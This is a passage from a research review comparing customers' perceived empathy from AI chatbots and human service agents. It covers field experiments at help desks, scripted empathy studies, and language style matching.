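| Luo and colleagues | Customers' impressions of the bot, in an additional analysis | Purchases |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | None | Customers' writing style, sentiment in their messages, employees' workload |
| Wang and colleagues | A language model's coding of employees' messages | Customer ratings, repeat contacts, length of chat |
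| Zhang and Narayandas | A language model's coding of employees' messages | Sentiment in customers' messages, speed of response |

None of these experiments compared customers' own empathy ratings of human and AI agents at a help desk. The other outcomes are poor substitutes because they also depend on factors besides empathy, such as the remedy.

The sales experiment is mainly of historical interest because it appeared in *Marketing Science* years before companies could use anything like current language models. More than 6,200 customers received highly structured calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

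Luo and colleagues found that customers saw the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later in the call weakened the effect, as did customers' previous experience with AI. But a sales call differs from a service encounter because the company, not the customer, is asking for something. A person who learns that the caller is a machine can lose interest before hearing the offer and be no worse off, whereas Ms Brandt would still need her door replaced after learning that she was talking to a chatbot. The fall in purchases is therefore very weak evidence of how much less empathy she would perceive from a labelled chatbot.

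### Why raw comparisons mislead

Many companies let an AI agent answer first and pass the chats it can't handle to employees, who then get harder problems and angrier customers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 customers have an easy problem and 100 have a hard one, and that they would give these invented ratings from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 4.5 | 2.5 |
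| AI agent | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The employees are better at both easy and hard chats. But if the AI agent keeps all the easy chats and passes on all the hard ones, the AI will average 4.2 in the company's records and the employees 2.5. If the company instead assigned customers at random and each agent had to finish the chat, the employees would average 4.3 and the AI about 3.9.

A rating given after a hand-over between an AI and a human agent reflects both agents, even if the company credits it to only one. Customers who insist on a human from the start may dislike AI regardless of what it writes. A fair comparison has to start with similar customers in each group and count everything that happens to them afterwards, including hand-overs.

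### An AI agent with human supervisors at Alibaba

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 service workers to two groups in August 2024. For 17 days, an AI agent built on a large language model answered suitable chats for 302 of them, while they supervised it and handled their other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the agent started. Only 5.8% of the chats were simple enough for the AI, but the company classified chats the same way for both groups, so the researchers could compare similar chats.

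When the worker had the AI agent, customers whose chats were suitable for it gave ratings 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. This figure includes chats that a worker eventually took over. The chats were about 15% shorter. The share of customers who contacted the company again about the same issue within seven days did not change significantly in the main analysis, which was by day, but there was a small, significant rise in an alternative analysis by hour.

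A worker took over a chat when software detected that the problem was beyond the AI (a technical escalation) or that the customer was frustrated or suspicious (an emotional escalation), or when the worker decided to step in. Wang and colleagues matched each of these chats, and each chat the AI finished alone, with a similar one that a worker without the AI agent had handled from the start. The table shows the differences, with those significant at the 5% level in bold.

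| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Customer rating | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Length of chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | **−0.86** | −0.6 | **−48%** |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | −0.01 | +0.4 | **+21%** |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | **−0.93** | **+6.0** | **+50%** |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | **−0.52** | −3.2 | **+10%** |

The percentages for length are converted from logarithmic coefficients. Wang and colleagues read those coefficients directly as percentages, so they report a 64.6% reduction in length for the chats that the AI finished alone.

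Wang and colleagues concentrate on emotional escalations, which had the largest drop in ratings but were rare. Weighting the four rating differences by their shares of chats gives an overall drop of 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 from the full experiment. Less than a fifth of this drop comes from emotional escalations, and about two thirds comes from chats that the AI finished alone. Those chats looked successful because no one had to step in and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

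The researchers attribute the lower ratings in those chats to the AI's communication style. Low perceived empathy could be part of this, but they did not measure the empathy of the AI's messages. Customers may also have felt rushed, since the chats took about half as long, or disliked the idea of talking to a machine. The lower ratings could therefore reflect a text effect, a label effect or neither. Customers rated only 17% of all chats, and those who did may not be typical.

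Matching reduces the selection problem for the separate rows but doesn't remove it. The researchers matched chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the emotion and urgency in the customer's first message. They could not match on how easily the customer would become angry later. In emotional escalations, customers by definition grew frustrated or suspicious, while many customers in the matched human chats presumably stayed calm, so the 0.93-point drop probably overstates the harm the AI did. Selection also makes the result for unescalated chats more striking, because the monitoring had already removed many of the unhappiest customers from that group.

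### How the workers' empathy was coded

To study what workers did after taking over, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5, a language model developed by Alibaba, to code 7,541 escalated chats. The model scored a worker's messages 1 for empathy if they were mechanical, 2 if the empathy was general or came from a template, and 3 if it was tailored to the chat, so the top score required personalisation. The prompt specified that a standard apology alone did not count as high empathy.

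In one example, a customer who had paid 653 for an order was refunded only 598. The AI agent said it was deeply sorry, then said there was no issue with the refund. The worker who took over found that a service fee was missing from the refund request and arranged to return the rest. The worker's messages, which were warm and full of good wishes, scored 2 for empathy and 3 for the quality of the solution.

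| After the worker took over | Technical escalation | Emotional escalation | Worker stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Providing a solution (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Being proactive (0 or 1) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |

Coded empathy was low in all three kinds of hand-over and hardly differed between them. With an average of about 1.7, at least a quarter of the workers' contributions must have been mechanical. Human agents at a busy help desk are not necessarily as warm as people imagine when an experiment describes an agent as "human". Workers who took over from the AI after an emotional escalation showed frustrated customers no more empathy than they showed customers with a technical problem, and they asked fewer questions and offered worse solutions.

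Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on customers who seemed impossible to satisfy. They also argue for stepping in sooner, because emotional escalations tended to happen late in a chat, whereas workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier and their ratings fell less. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing. Workers could choose which chats to step into, and may have chosen the ones that still looked promising.

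The coding was more consistent than the model-based empathy ratings at NatWest. Two research assistants coded 500 of the chats, and their agreed scores matched the model's 95% of the time. However, they used the same definitions and examples as the model, so the match mostly shows that the model applied the rules as intended. The customers may have judged the messages differently. The model also coded only what workers wrote after a hand-over, so the experiment does not compare human and AI empathy, even as rated by an outside judge.

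Workers who had the AI agent received ratings 0.09 points higher in chats that didn't involve it, and they switched away from those chats less often to attend to someone else. Across all chats, the effect on ratings was small and not significant (+0.06). If AI takes over some routine work, customers who still talk to an employee may get more attention, which would widen the gap between the company's human and AI agents even if the AI stayed the same.

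### Employees who use AI suggestions

Zhang and Narayandas tested a different arrangement, in which the customer always talks to an employee and the AI only suggests replies. Their year-long experiment involved 138 employees and over 250,000 conversations. With the suggestions, employees responded 22% faster and sent more messages. Their messages also showed more empathy, gave more information and offered better solutions, as coded by language models, and empathy increased the most. Inexperienced employees gained the most speed, with an estimated 70.3% reduction in response time for a brand new employee.

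As at Alibaba, the researchers measured empathy in the employees' messages rather than asking customers about it. They also measured the sentiment of what customers wrote. Sentiment improved notably when customers wanted to cancel a subscription, where the AI could help the employee find out why and propose an alternative. It barely improved for repeat complaints, which involved recurring problems, such as failed deliveries, that a kinder reply could not fix. This is some of the clearest evidence from a working help desk that better wording has limits when the practical problem remains.

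Fast replies could also do harm. Customers who had first dealt with an unsuccessful chatbot suspected that they were still talking to a bot when an employee replied very quickly. In those chats, slower replies improved sentiment. An AI may well have drafted the reply that the employee sent. Rubin's team found that such suspicions lower perceived empathy, so an employee who uses AI may lose some of the benefit of replying under a human name even if the AI use is never disclosed.

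### Employees who work behind a chatbot

The telecommunications company in Gnewuch and colleagues' experiment did the reverse. Customers chatted with "Lisa, an automated chatbot", but when the software's confidence in its interpretation of a message was below 95%, an employee approved, edited or replaced its suggested reply. Employees stepped in during 60.8% of the chats. Customers who did not know employees were involved sometimes read a human's words under a chatbot's name, which otherwise happens mainly in crossed designs.

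In February 2019, the researchers randomly varied what 8,966 customers learned about the employees. Some read in the greeting that a human colleague would answer if Lisa couldn't. Others learned about a human colleague only when one stepped in. The rest received both messages or neither.

Customers who learned about the employees at the start wrote more as they would to a person. Their messages averaged 8.8 words, against 7.1 with no disclosure, and were more complex and closer to full sentences. A follow-up online experiment suggested that they wanted to make a good impression on whoever might be reading. The 2019 software had more trouble processing the longer messages, so employees had to reply more often, 1.03 times per chat instead of 0.74. A current language model would probably handle full sentences much better, so the increase in employee replies may now be smaller.

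The experiment did not measure perceived empathy, and the company had no satisfaction ratings for these chats. Automated analysis found that customers' messages were slightly more negative when the greeting mentioned employees (p = 0.018), but this does not show that they found the service less caring. Gnewuch and colleagues point out that customers may be more willing to vent frustration when they know that a person might read it, or more impatient with a bot when they know that humans are available.

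The study missed an opportunity by not ending with a single question about how well Lisa had understood the customer. The answers would have shown whether knowing about the humans changed perceived empathy. The design was almost ideal for measuring such a label effect on real customers, because the company assigned the disclosures at random, and employees had the same stock of prepared replies as the chatbot and behaved similarly in every group.

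### Coaching people to express empathy

AI can also train employees before they talk to customers, leaving them to write their own messages. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, tested this with 968 Americans. Each participant had three four-minute text conversations with a language model playing someone with a personal or workplace problem, such as a relative's cancer or a lost job, and tried to offer support. Between conversations, some participants received personalised feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short training videos, some had both, and a control group had neither.

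The AI coach improved all six behaviours that the researchers had planned to measure. Compared with the control group, participants with the coach asked more questions that encouraged the other party to talk (by 0.59 standard deviations), validated feelings more (0.47) and showed more understanding (0.46). They also gave less unsolicited advice, dismissed feelings less and talked less about themselves. Improvement was greater than measurement error could explain for 21.6% of participants with the coach, 9.0% of those who watched the videos and 2.9% of the control group.

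People who described themselves as empathic were no better at expressing empathy than anyone else. This suggests that help desk employees may care about customers without their replies showing it, and that human agents' lower scores in blind ratings partly reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of concern. The coaching did not make everyone sound the same, although that is a risk when many employees accept suggestions from one AI system.

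A language model scored the six behaviours and another language model role was the person in distress, so no human received the support in the main experiment. In a follow-up, independent human raters generally found the higher-scoring conversations more empathic, but they hadn't received the support either. The training would also need changes before a company could use it. The coach discouraged participants from giving unsolicited advice, which makes sense when someone is grieving. But Ms Brandt has asked for a solution, and would be unlikely to feel understood by an employee who explored her disappointment at length without telling her the date of the repair.

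## Whether more empathic wording helps an AI agent

A company can change its chatbot's wording for every customer in an afternoon, while training employees to sound more empathic takes longer. The simplest change is to add generic empathic wording, such as "I understand how frustrating this must be". In some experiments this made a chatbot seem almost as empathic as a person, but in others customers found it fake or intrusive.

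### Returning uncomfortable shoes

Liu-Thompkins and colleagues argued in 2022 that when a chatbot acknowledges a customer's frustration, it helps her see the problem more calmly and makes the conversation feel more social, so that rapport can develop. People already treat a conversation with an employee as social, so empathic wording should help a chatbot more than an employee, and the gap between them should shrink.

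They tested this prediction with 525 Americans who had used a service chatbot. Each participant read one of four dialogues in which a customer called Emma returned shoes because the soles hurt her feet. The agent was either a chatbot or an employee called James, and followed either a low-empathy or a high-empathy script. The paper's online supplement, *Web Appendix 1. Summary of Current AI Marketing Applications*, contains all four scripts. These are the agent's replies at two points in the conversation.

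| Script | When Emma complains | When Emma likes another pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, low empathy | "What is your order number?" | "You are welcome." |
| James, low empathy | "I can assist you with that. Could you please provide your order number?" | "You are welcome." |
| Chatbot, high empathy | "Ouch! I'm sorry that the shoes are uncomfortable for you." | "So happy you like them, Emma!" |
| James, high empathy | The same as the chatbot | "You are very welcome, Emma!" |

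Participants rated the agent's empathy and what they thought the experience had been like for Emma. The last column shows gap closure, which is the chatbot's gain from the high-empathy script minus James's gain.

| Average rating | James, low | Chatbot, low | James, high | Chatbot, high | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall empathy (one question) | 5.71 | 4.70 | 6.08 | 5.93 | 0.86 |
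| Perspective-taking | 5.31 | 4.56 | 5.77 | 5.47 | 0.45 |
| Empathic concern | 5.52 | 4.99 | 6.12 | 5.86 | 0.27 |
| Emotional contagion | 4.46 | 3.74 | 5.01 | 4.75 | 0.46 |
| Emma's mood | 6.14 | 5.65 | 6.10 | 5.96 | 0.35 |
| How social the exchange was | 5.44 | 4.62 | 5.55 | 5.33 | 0.60 |
| Human contact and warmth | 5.68 | 4.60 | 5.74 | 5.59 | 0.93 |

The high-empathy script closed about 85% of the gap on the single question about overall empathy. A direct test confirmed that the gap had narrowed (p < 0.001), and the published standard deviations imply that it narrowed by roughly 0.4 to 1.3 points (95% interval). The evidence from the three component scales is weaker. The gap was smaller on each of them with the high-empathy script, but a test of all three together found no significant change.

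The three ratings of Emma's experience did show a significant change when tested together. The largest change was on a scale covering "human" contact, warmth and sensitivity, which is close to measuring whether the chatbot seemed like a person. James also had little room to improve on some ratings. With the low-empathy script, he already averaged 6.14 for Emma's mood on what appears to be a seven-point scale.

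More seriously, the scripts differed in much more than empathic wording. The high-empathy agent found the order in Emma's account, remembered that she usually has returns collected and suggested a similar pair of shoes without being asked. With the low-empathy agent, Emma had to supply the order number, choose a return method and ask for an alternative herself. Participants may have favoured the high-empathy agent for its better service, some of which was personalisation, rather than for its sympathy.

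The chatbot and James also followed slightly different scripts. In the low-empathy version, James offered to help before he asked for the order number, while the chatbot just demanded it. In the high-empathy version, the chatbot was "so happy" for Emma, while James was only polite. The first difference probably widened the original gap, and the second probably helped the chatbot catch up, so both would exaggerate how much the gap closed.

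The calls with Mario are another reason for caution. The AI version gave the same apology but scored much lower on empathy, so an apology does not reliably close the gap by itself. The word "tries" in the rating statements can't fully explain the difference, because all three of Liu-Thompkins and colleagues' perspective-taking statements begin "This agent tried to", and the gap on them was only 0.30 points with the high-empathy script. Their participants may have been more used to chatbots, or Emma's evident satisfaction may have influenced them.

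### Parcels, restaurants and identity cards

Empathic wording can also help when nothing has gone wrong. Rohden and Espartel, in *Emotional artificial intelligence* (2026), report three experiments in which people read a short exchange with a neutral or an empathic chatbot. The three main samples total 579 participants, and the abstract's figure of 643 appears to include a pretest. All ratings are on a five-point scale, with the neutral chatbot's average first.

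| Task | Added wording | Perceived empathy | Satisfaction | d for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a parcel | "I hope to help you find your package." | 2.73 → 4.00 | 3.44 → 3.97 | 0.71 |
| Reserving a restaurant table | "I believe this will be the ideal atmosphere for a celebration." | 3.33 → 4.36 | 4.05 → 4.35 | 0.36 |
| Booking a hotel suite | "I believe the suite is a great choice to celebrate this moment." | 3.31 → 3.98 | 3.69 → 3.99 | 0.34 |

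Participants were also more willing to recommend the service after reading the empathic version. In the restaurant and hotel experiments, they rated the empathic chatbot much warmer (by 1.29 and 0.76 points) and slightly more competent (by 0.28 and 0.21). So empathic wording did not make the chatbot seem less capable, at least for simple tasks it completed.

None of the three experiments included a human agent, so they can't show whether the gap narrowed. The restaurant and hotel replies also referred to the customer's celebration, so they were partly tailored.

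Li, Zhou and Hu (2026) found a much larger effect in a public service in *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of Government Chatbot Empathy*. Their 148 participants, most of them under 28, imagined asking a Chinese government chatbot how to renew an identity card. Average willingness to keep using the chatbot was 3.33 out of 7 with the low-empathy script and 5.64 with the high-empathy one (d = 1.47). Perceived empathy rose from 4.22 to 5.88 (d ≈ 1.3).

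If the script increased willingness only by increasing perceived empathy, it should have affected willingness less than empathy, because other things also influence willingness. It affected willingness more, which suggests that something else in the script helped. The high-empathy chatbot offered to explain the process step by step, check which cities accepted remote applications and look for a faster service. The imaginary citizen also called it "so thoughtful", which cued participants to judge it favourably. One of the chatbot's sympathetic guesses was wrong. It said it understood that the citizen might need the card urgently, and the citizen answered that there was no rush.

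In a second experiment, 120 people read the same scripts. Half imagined having five minutes to finish before the service failed, and the others imagined only having to manage their time well. The high-empathy script made participants feel more engaged in the conversation when they had no fixed deadline (coefficient 0.77), but had no detectable effect when they had one (−0.11, p = 0.59). The difference between these effects was statistically significant.

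Li and colleagues report the same pattern for how informative the chatbot seemed, but the evidence for this is weaker. The estimated benefit of empathy was nearly the same without the deadline (0.80) as with it (0.69), but the second estimate is far less precise. They also suggest that a high-empathy chatbot may make people less willing to return when a deadline is close. However, the published results of this experiment cover engagement and information but not willingness to return, and finding no benefit does not show harm. Like Rohden and Espartel, they did not include a human agent.

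### Warm but less authentic

A chatbot can seem warmer and more fake at the same time. *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (Seitz, 2024) measured both impressions. In the first experiment, 355 participants with an average age of 26 imagined having chest pain that spread to their arms and described it to a scripted chatbot. All four versions of the chatbot told them that muscular tension was the most likely cause, and the versions differed only in three or four short phrases.

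| Version | Example | Warmth | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | None | 4.22 | 5.45 |
| Feeling with the user | "I can empathize well with your situation now." | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| Feeling for the user | "I feel sorry for you." | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Offering help | "I will give my best to help you." | 4.78 | 4.90 |

Every kind of empathic phrase made the chatbot seem warmer but less authentic. Perceived authenticity is how much the chatbot seems to be itself, rather than faking its identity or acting to please the user.

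These two changes almost cancelled out. Each additional point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust, and each additional point of authenticity went with 0.28 points more. For the chatbot that claimed to feel with the user, the calculation is:

- through warmth: 0.68 × 0.36 ≈ +0.24
- through authenticity: −1.02 × 0.28 ≈ −0.29

The net change in trust is about −0.04 before rounding. Seitz found no significant overall effect of any version on trust or on willingness to use the chatbot. The links in the second step are only correlations, as in the mediation analysis of the calls with Mario, so the calculation shows how the effects could cancel but doesn't prove that they did. A company would keep or remove the phrases depending on whether it asked only about warmth or only about authenticity.

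Offering help best balanced empathy and authenticity. It reduced authenticity about half as much as claiming to feel with the user, though Seitz had expected no reduction because an offer of help makes no claim about feelings. In a pretest with 177 people, the chatbot that offered help scored 4.95 for overall empathy on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.57 for feeling with the user, 4.45 for feeling for the user and 3.67 for no empathy. The three empathic versions did not differ significantly from one another.

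The empathic wording in Rohden and Espartel's restaurant experiment may have had a similar hidden drawback. Among participants who found the chatbot equally warm, those who read the empathic version were 0.46 points less satisfied. Some of them may have found the enthusiasm fake. However, warmth and satisfaction ratings can both reflect a general good impression, and this overlap can produce a negative result like this even if nobody minded the wording.

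Seitz found the loss of authenticity again in a second experiment with chatbots. In a third experiment, with a human agent, the same kinds of phrases did not reduce authenticity. This suggests that empathic wording widens the human-AI difference in authenticity. But the human agent appeared in a separate experiment, so Seitz did not test that difference directly.

People may still mind a chatbot's pretence less than a person's, as the experiments on simulated empathy suggest.

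### Sympathy that provokes resistance

*Bots with Empathy* (Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang, *MIS Quarterly*, 2026) reports the least favourable results. According to the University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026), chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions in three customer service experiments, including one with a live chatbot built on a large language model. The article gives "I share your frustration" as an example of what employees say to calm upset customers.

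These messages often provoked reactance when they came from chatbots. Reactance is a defensive response to feeling that someone is threatening your control or crossing a boundary. If Ms Brandt writes angrily about the scratched door, for example, she has chosen to report the damage, but not to have software assess her mood. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognise and respond to their emotions. They then considered the chatbot less competent and rated the service quality and their satisfaction lower.

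Empathy from a human agent was still beneficial. This implies that empathic wording widens the gap, since it helps the human agent and hurts the chatbot. The university's summary gives no ratings, so the size of the change is unclear, but Liu-Thompkins and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction.

The live chatbot makes this study more relevant to current help desks than experiments that use only fixed scripts. Empathic messages backfired even though a language model can refer to what the customer wrote, which makes it less likely that the problem was simply clumsy rule-based wording.

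Before *Bots with Empathy*, Han, Yin and Zhang wrote a separate conference paper, *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (2022). In it, they distinguished between customers annoyed by a bad experience with the product or service and customers annoyed by a failure of the chatbot itself. They predicted that empathy about the bad experience would make the chatbot seem warmer and improve ratings of the service, while empathy about its own failure would make it seem less competent and lower them. Their laboratory experiments gave what they call suggestive evidence for both predictions.

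The conference paper may be an early stage of the same project, but it tests a different idea, and its explanation is based on warmth and competence rather than reactance. Without better evidence, the two can't be treated as the same study. The conference paper also isn't fully independent confirmation that chatbot empathy can backfire, since the same team produced both.

### Cheerfulness that customers don't expect

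Cheerfulness differs from empathy because it expresses the agent's own feeling instead of responding to the customer's. For example, a chatbot that says it is delighted to process a complaint is cheerful but not empathic. Companies often use both to make a chatbot seem more human, and cheerfulness has a similar problem.

Han, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Bots with Feelings*, proposed that a cheerful chatbot influences customers in two opposing ways. Customers may catch some of the good mood, which improves their ratings, but they may also be put off because they did not expect a machine to have emotions. The researchers call this second effect expectation-disconfirmation, and others call it expectation violation. It is weaker for human employees, because customers expect people to have feelings. Three laboratory experiments supported this account. Positive emotion improved service ratings less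 when it came from an AI than from a human, so cheerful wording tends to widen the gap between them.

Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) reports that the final experiment randomly assigned 177 undergraduates to chatbots that either expressed positive emotion or did not. Their reactions also depended on the kind of relationship they expected. Some people treat service as an exchange in which each side does its part. Students with this attitude rated their satisfaction at 6.71 with the unemotional chatbot and 6.28 with the cheerful one, according to a newspaper article copied on Readwise. They preferred the unemotional version even when the chatbot did what they wanted.

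The team ran these experiments in 2019 and 2020, according to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*. Customers have since become used to chatbots that greet them warmly and congratulate them on their questions. If surprise caused the problem, the problem should have shrunk. A loss of authenticity might last longer, because people can be used to a machine's sympathy and still find it fake. Reactance might last longer still, since a customer who dislikes having her mood assessed may dislike it more as software gets better at assessing it. These predictions follow from the three explanations, but the experiments do not test them against each other.

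### Why the results differ

Only some of these studies can show whether the wording affects the gap, because the others tested AI agents alone.

| Study | Situation | Human agent | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu-Thompkins and colleagues | Returning shoes | Yes | Helped the AI more than the human |
| *Bots with Empathy* | Service failure | Yes | Hurt the AI and helped the human |
| Han and colleagues, *Bots with Feelings* | Customer service, cheerful wording | Yes | Helped the AI less than the human |
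| Seitz | Advice on chest pain | In a separate experiment | Made the AI warmer but less authentic |
| Rohden and Espartel | Parcel, restaurant and hotel | No | Helped the AI |
| Li and colleagues | Renewing an identity card | No | Helped the AI, but not engagement under a deadline |

Of the three studies that compared AI and human agents directly, one found that empathic wording narrowed the gap and two found that it widened it. In the study where the gap narrowed, the high-empathy script also included better service. Generic empathic wording can clearly raise an AI agent's ratings, but the evidence that it narrows the gap is weak.

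Who caused the problem may explain some of the disagreement. The uncomfortable shoes were the retailer's fault, so the chatbot could sympathise without drawing attention to any mistake of its own. If a chatbot misreads Ms Brandt's order number three times and then says it understands her frustration, the sympathy reminds her that the chatbot caused it. Han and colleagues predicted this pattern in the conference paper.

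Other research on failures by AI agents is more favourable. In *No Hard Feelings*, people asked a voice assistant to resolve a service problem. The experiment varied whether the assistant was empathic and whether the interaction failed or went smoothly. Empathy increased satisfaction and reduced verbal aggression, apparently because the assistant seemed to have more of a mind. In *Bots with Empathy*, the idea of a machine that recognises emotions had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that a calm voice conveys concern without the assistant having to say that it shares the customer's frustration, but neither study tests this. The voice experiment also had no human agent.

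*Seeking empathy or suggesting a solution?* (Haupt, Rozumowski and colleagues, 2023) compared two messages from a chatbot that had failed to answer a request. One suggested a solution, and the other asked the customer for understanding. Both improved customers' reactions. The suggestion made the chatbot seem more competent, while the request for understanding made it seem warmer. Which worked better depended on how often the chatbot had failed and whom customers blamed. The study tested asking for empathy rather than offering it, but the result suggests that a chatbot can recover from its own mistake by addressing doubts about its competence.

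The AI label does more harm to replies that claim to share a customer's feeling than to replies that show understanding. Liu-Thompkins and colleagues, who advocate artificial empathy, advise that AI agents mirror customers' positive emotions but not their anger or frustration, because mirrored anger can make a conversation more hostile. They had therefore already warned against the kind of mirrored messages used in *Bots with Empathy*.

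Replacing "share" with "understand" may not be enough, however. The chatbots in *Bots with Empathy* both acknowledged and mirrored emotions, so the harm could have come from either. In Seitz's experiment, the chatbot that felt with the user also said "I can well understand your concerns", and it lost the most authenticity. But Seitz also cites an experiment by Liu and Sundar (2018) in which a health chatbot made people feel more supported when it expressed sympathy or claimed to share their feelings than when it claimed to understand them. People with a health worry may want comfort more than customers with a damaged appliance do.

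Based on Seitz's results, an offer of help seems the safest empathic wording. A plain apology may also be less risky than these experiments imply. Seitz's chatbot wasn't responsible for the chest pain, so when it said "I feel sorry for you", the phrase could only express a feeling. "We are sorry that your machine arrived damaged" also admits a fault on the company's behalf, which a chatbot can do without having feelings. None of the experiments described here tested these two meanings of "sorry" separately.

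Choosing an agent's words is harder when the customer is angry. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih that reports an experiment on workplace tension with more than 1,200 participants. Those who used a chatbot that validated their feelings were less angry than those whose chatbot did not acknowledge them. But those chatbots probably hadn't caused the anger. A help desk chatbot represents the company that delivered the scratched machine, so its sympathy may seem like an attempt to calm the customer down cheaply. The experiment also measured anger as an outcome, so it can't show whether the same sentence works differently on angry and calm customers.

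Finally, most of the favourable results involve problems the agent solved or questions it answered. Emma returned her shoes and found a better pair, the restaurant and hotel confirmed their bookings, and the citizen learned how to renew the card. In these cases, customers got what they wanted as well as friendly wording. Such wording is much less likely to help when it replaces a solution, as it did for the Alibaba customer whose refund was too small.

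## Whether matching the customer's language narrows the gap

Language matching depends on how the customer writes, whereas an empathic phrase can be the same for everyone. If Ms Brandt types "hi, door's scratched, can you swap it?", a matched reply might be "Hi, sorry about that! We can swap the door on Thursday." An unmatched reply might make the same apology and offer more formally: "Dear Ms Brandt, we apologise for the damage and would be pleased to replace the door on Thursday."

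No published experiment appears to vary both the type of agent and language matching while measuring perceived empathy. It is therefore unknown whether matching the customer's language narrows the gap, and the available evidence is indirect.

### Why adapting to someone's speech might seem empathic

Communication accommodation theory, developed by the psychologist Howard Giles and others, holds that people speak more like another person to reduce social distance and less like them to maintain it. People tend to feel closer to someone who adapts to them. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) includes word choice, pronouns, expressions of feeling and directness among the features that people adjust.

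Matching may also be a sign of real empathy. Luangrath, Peck and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Mimicry of Textual Paralanguage*, studied written substitutes for gestures and tone of voice, such as emoticons and "\*sigh\*". When participants answered a message from a friend, those with more empathic concern were more likely to use such substitutes themselves. If people have noticed this link in everyday life, they may take a matched reply to mean that the writer cares.

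The theory doesn't clearly predict how matching affects the human-AI gap. Employees probably adapt to customers a little without being told, so matching may help a chatbot with a rigid style more, which would narrow the gap. But matching may please people because it suggests that the speaker wants to be closer to them. Customers who believe that software wants nothing could discount its matching, as they discount its claims to share their feelings, and the gap would widen.

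An agent can also adapt too much, which researchers call overaccommodation. If the agent copied Ms Brandt's missing capitals and typing errors, she might think it was making fun of her.

### How researchers score a match

The usual score, language style matching, comes from Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010), in *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*. It counts function words, the short grammatical words that people choose with little thought, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. If a and b are the percentages of each person's words that belong to one category, the score for that category is

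1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Suppose articles make up 8% of Ms Brandt's words and 12% of the agent's. The formula divides the difference between the two rates by their sum and subtracts the result from 1, so the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. An agent who uses 4% articles also differs from her by four percentage points but scores only 1 − 4/12 = 0.67, because the sum is smaller. Identical rates score 1. Researchers average the scores for nine categories, according to Language Log's *Little words*. They also add 0.0001 to the denominator. LIWC's *Understanding and Using LSM*, a guide to the standard software, explains that this avoids dividing by zero when neither person uses a category.

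The score is unreliable for short messages. If Ms Brandt's message contains no articles, an agent who uses any scores 1 − b/b = 0, while an agent who also uses none scores 1. Service chats are often this short. *Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents* (Astvansh, 2025) describes retail chats in which customers wrote an average of about 19 words. At that length, one extra article changes the rate by about five percentage points. Averaging over nine categories helps, but the score for a single chat will still be very noisy.

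A high score also doesn't show that anyone adapted. The dissertation *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* points out that two people may have had similar styles before they met. To test accommodation, researchers have to make the agent adapt to some people and not to others.

### Employees and a basic bot in retail chats

Of the studies described here, only Astvansh's compares how closely human agents and a chatbot matched the language of real customers. The data come from an American shoe retailer and cover September 2020 to August 2021. The retailer's chatbot was a basic question-and-answer program, far simpler than current language models.

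In 96,833 chats, the bot passed the customer to an employee, so Astvansh could compare the bot's and the employee's messages with the same customer's. The employees' messages were more similar to the customers' than the bot's were on all three measures (shared words, shared characters and overall meaning).

However, Astvansh first removed very common words such as "the" and "of", which are largely the words that style matching counts, so the result is about the content of the messages, not their style. The bot also listed services that the customer hadn't asked about, and it averaged about 65 words per chat, compared with about 20 for employees.

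Length alone could produce some of the difference. The shared-word measure divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. If a customer and an employee each use 10 different words and share 4 of them, the similarity is 4/16, or 25%. If the bot uses 40 different words and shares the same 4 with the customer, the similarity falls to 4/46, or about 9%.

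Employees also shared the customer's main topic more often than the bot did (57.8% of chats against 42.9%). Astvansh then examined whether sharing a topic helped predict customers' engagement, measured as the average number of seconds between their messages. Adding the topic match to a model with 143 other variables reduced its typical prediction error by less than 1%, from 12.86 to 12.76. Adding how much each party wrote about the shared topic reduced the error to 12.71.

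These improvements in prediction are tiny, and they do not show that matching caused customers to behave differently. In an article for Stuff (2025), Astvansh writes that customers responded faster when employees' language was more similar to theirs, and links this to feeling "understood". But the study did not measure whether customers felt understood, and quick messages can also signal frustration. In one of the published transcripts, a customer waiting for an employee writes "are you there". This extra message shortens the average interval, so the study counts it as greater engagement.

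### Employees who match angry customers

Villarroel Ordenes, Grewal and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Dialogue Dynamics in Online Service Resolution*, applied the function-word score to 1,142 Twitter and Facebook conversations in which employees handled complaints. Online workers rated whether the solution met the customer's needs. The link between style matching and this rating was more favourable when the complaint was more negative. In two experiments, with 394 and 395 participants, the researchers edited the conversations and reported results that supported the first study.

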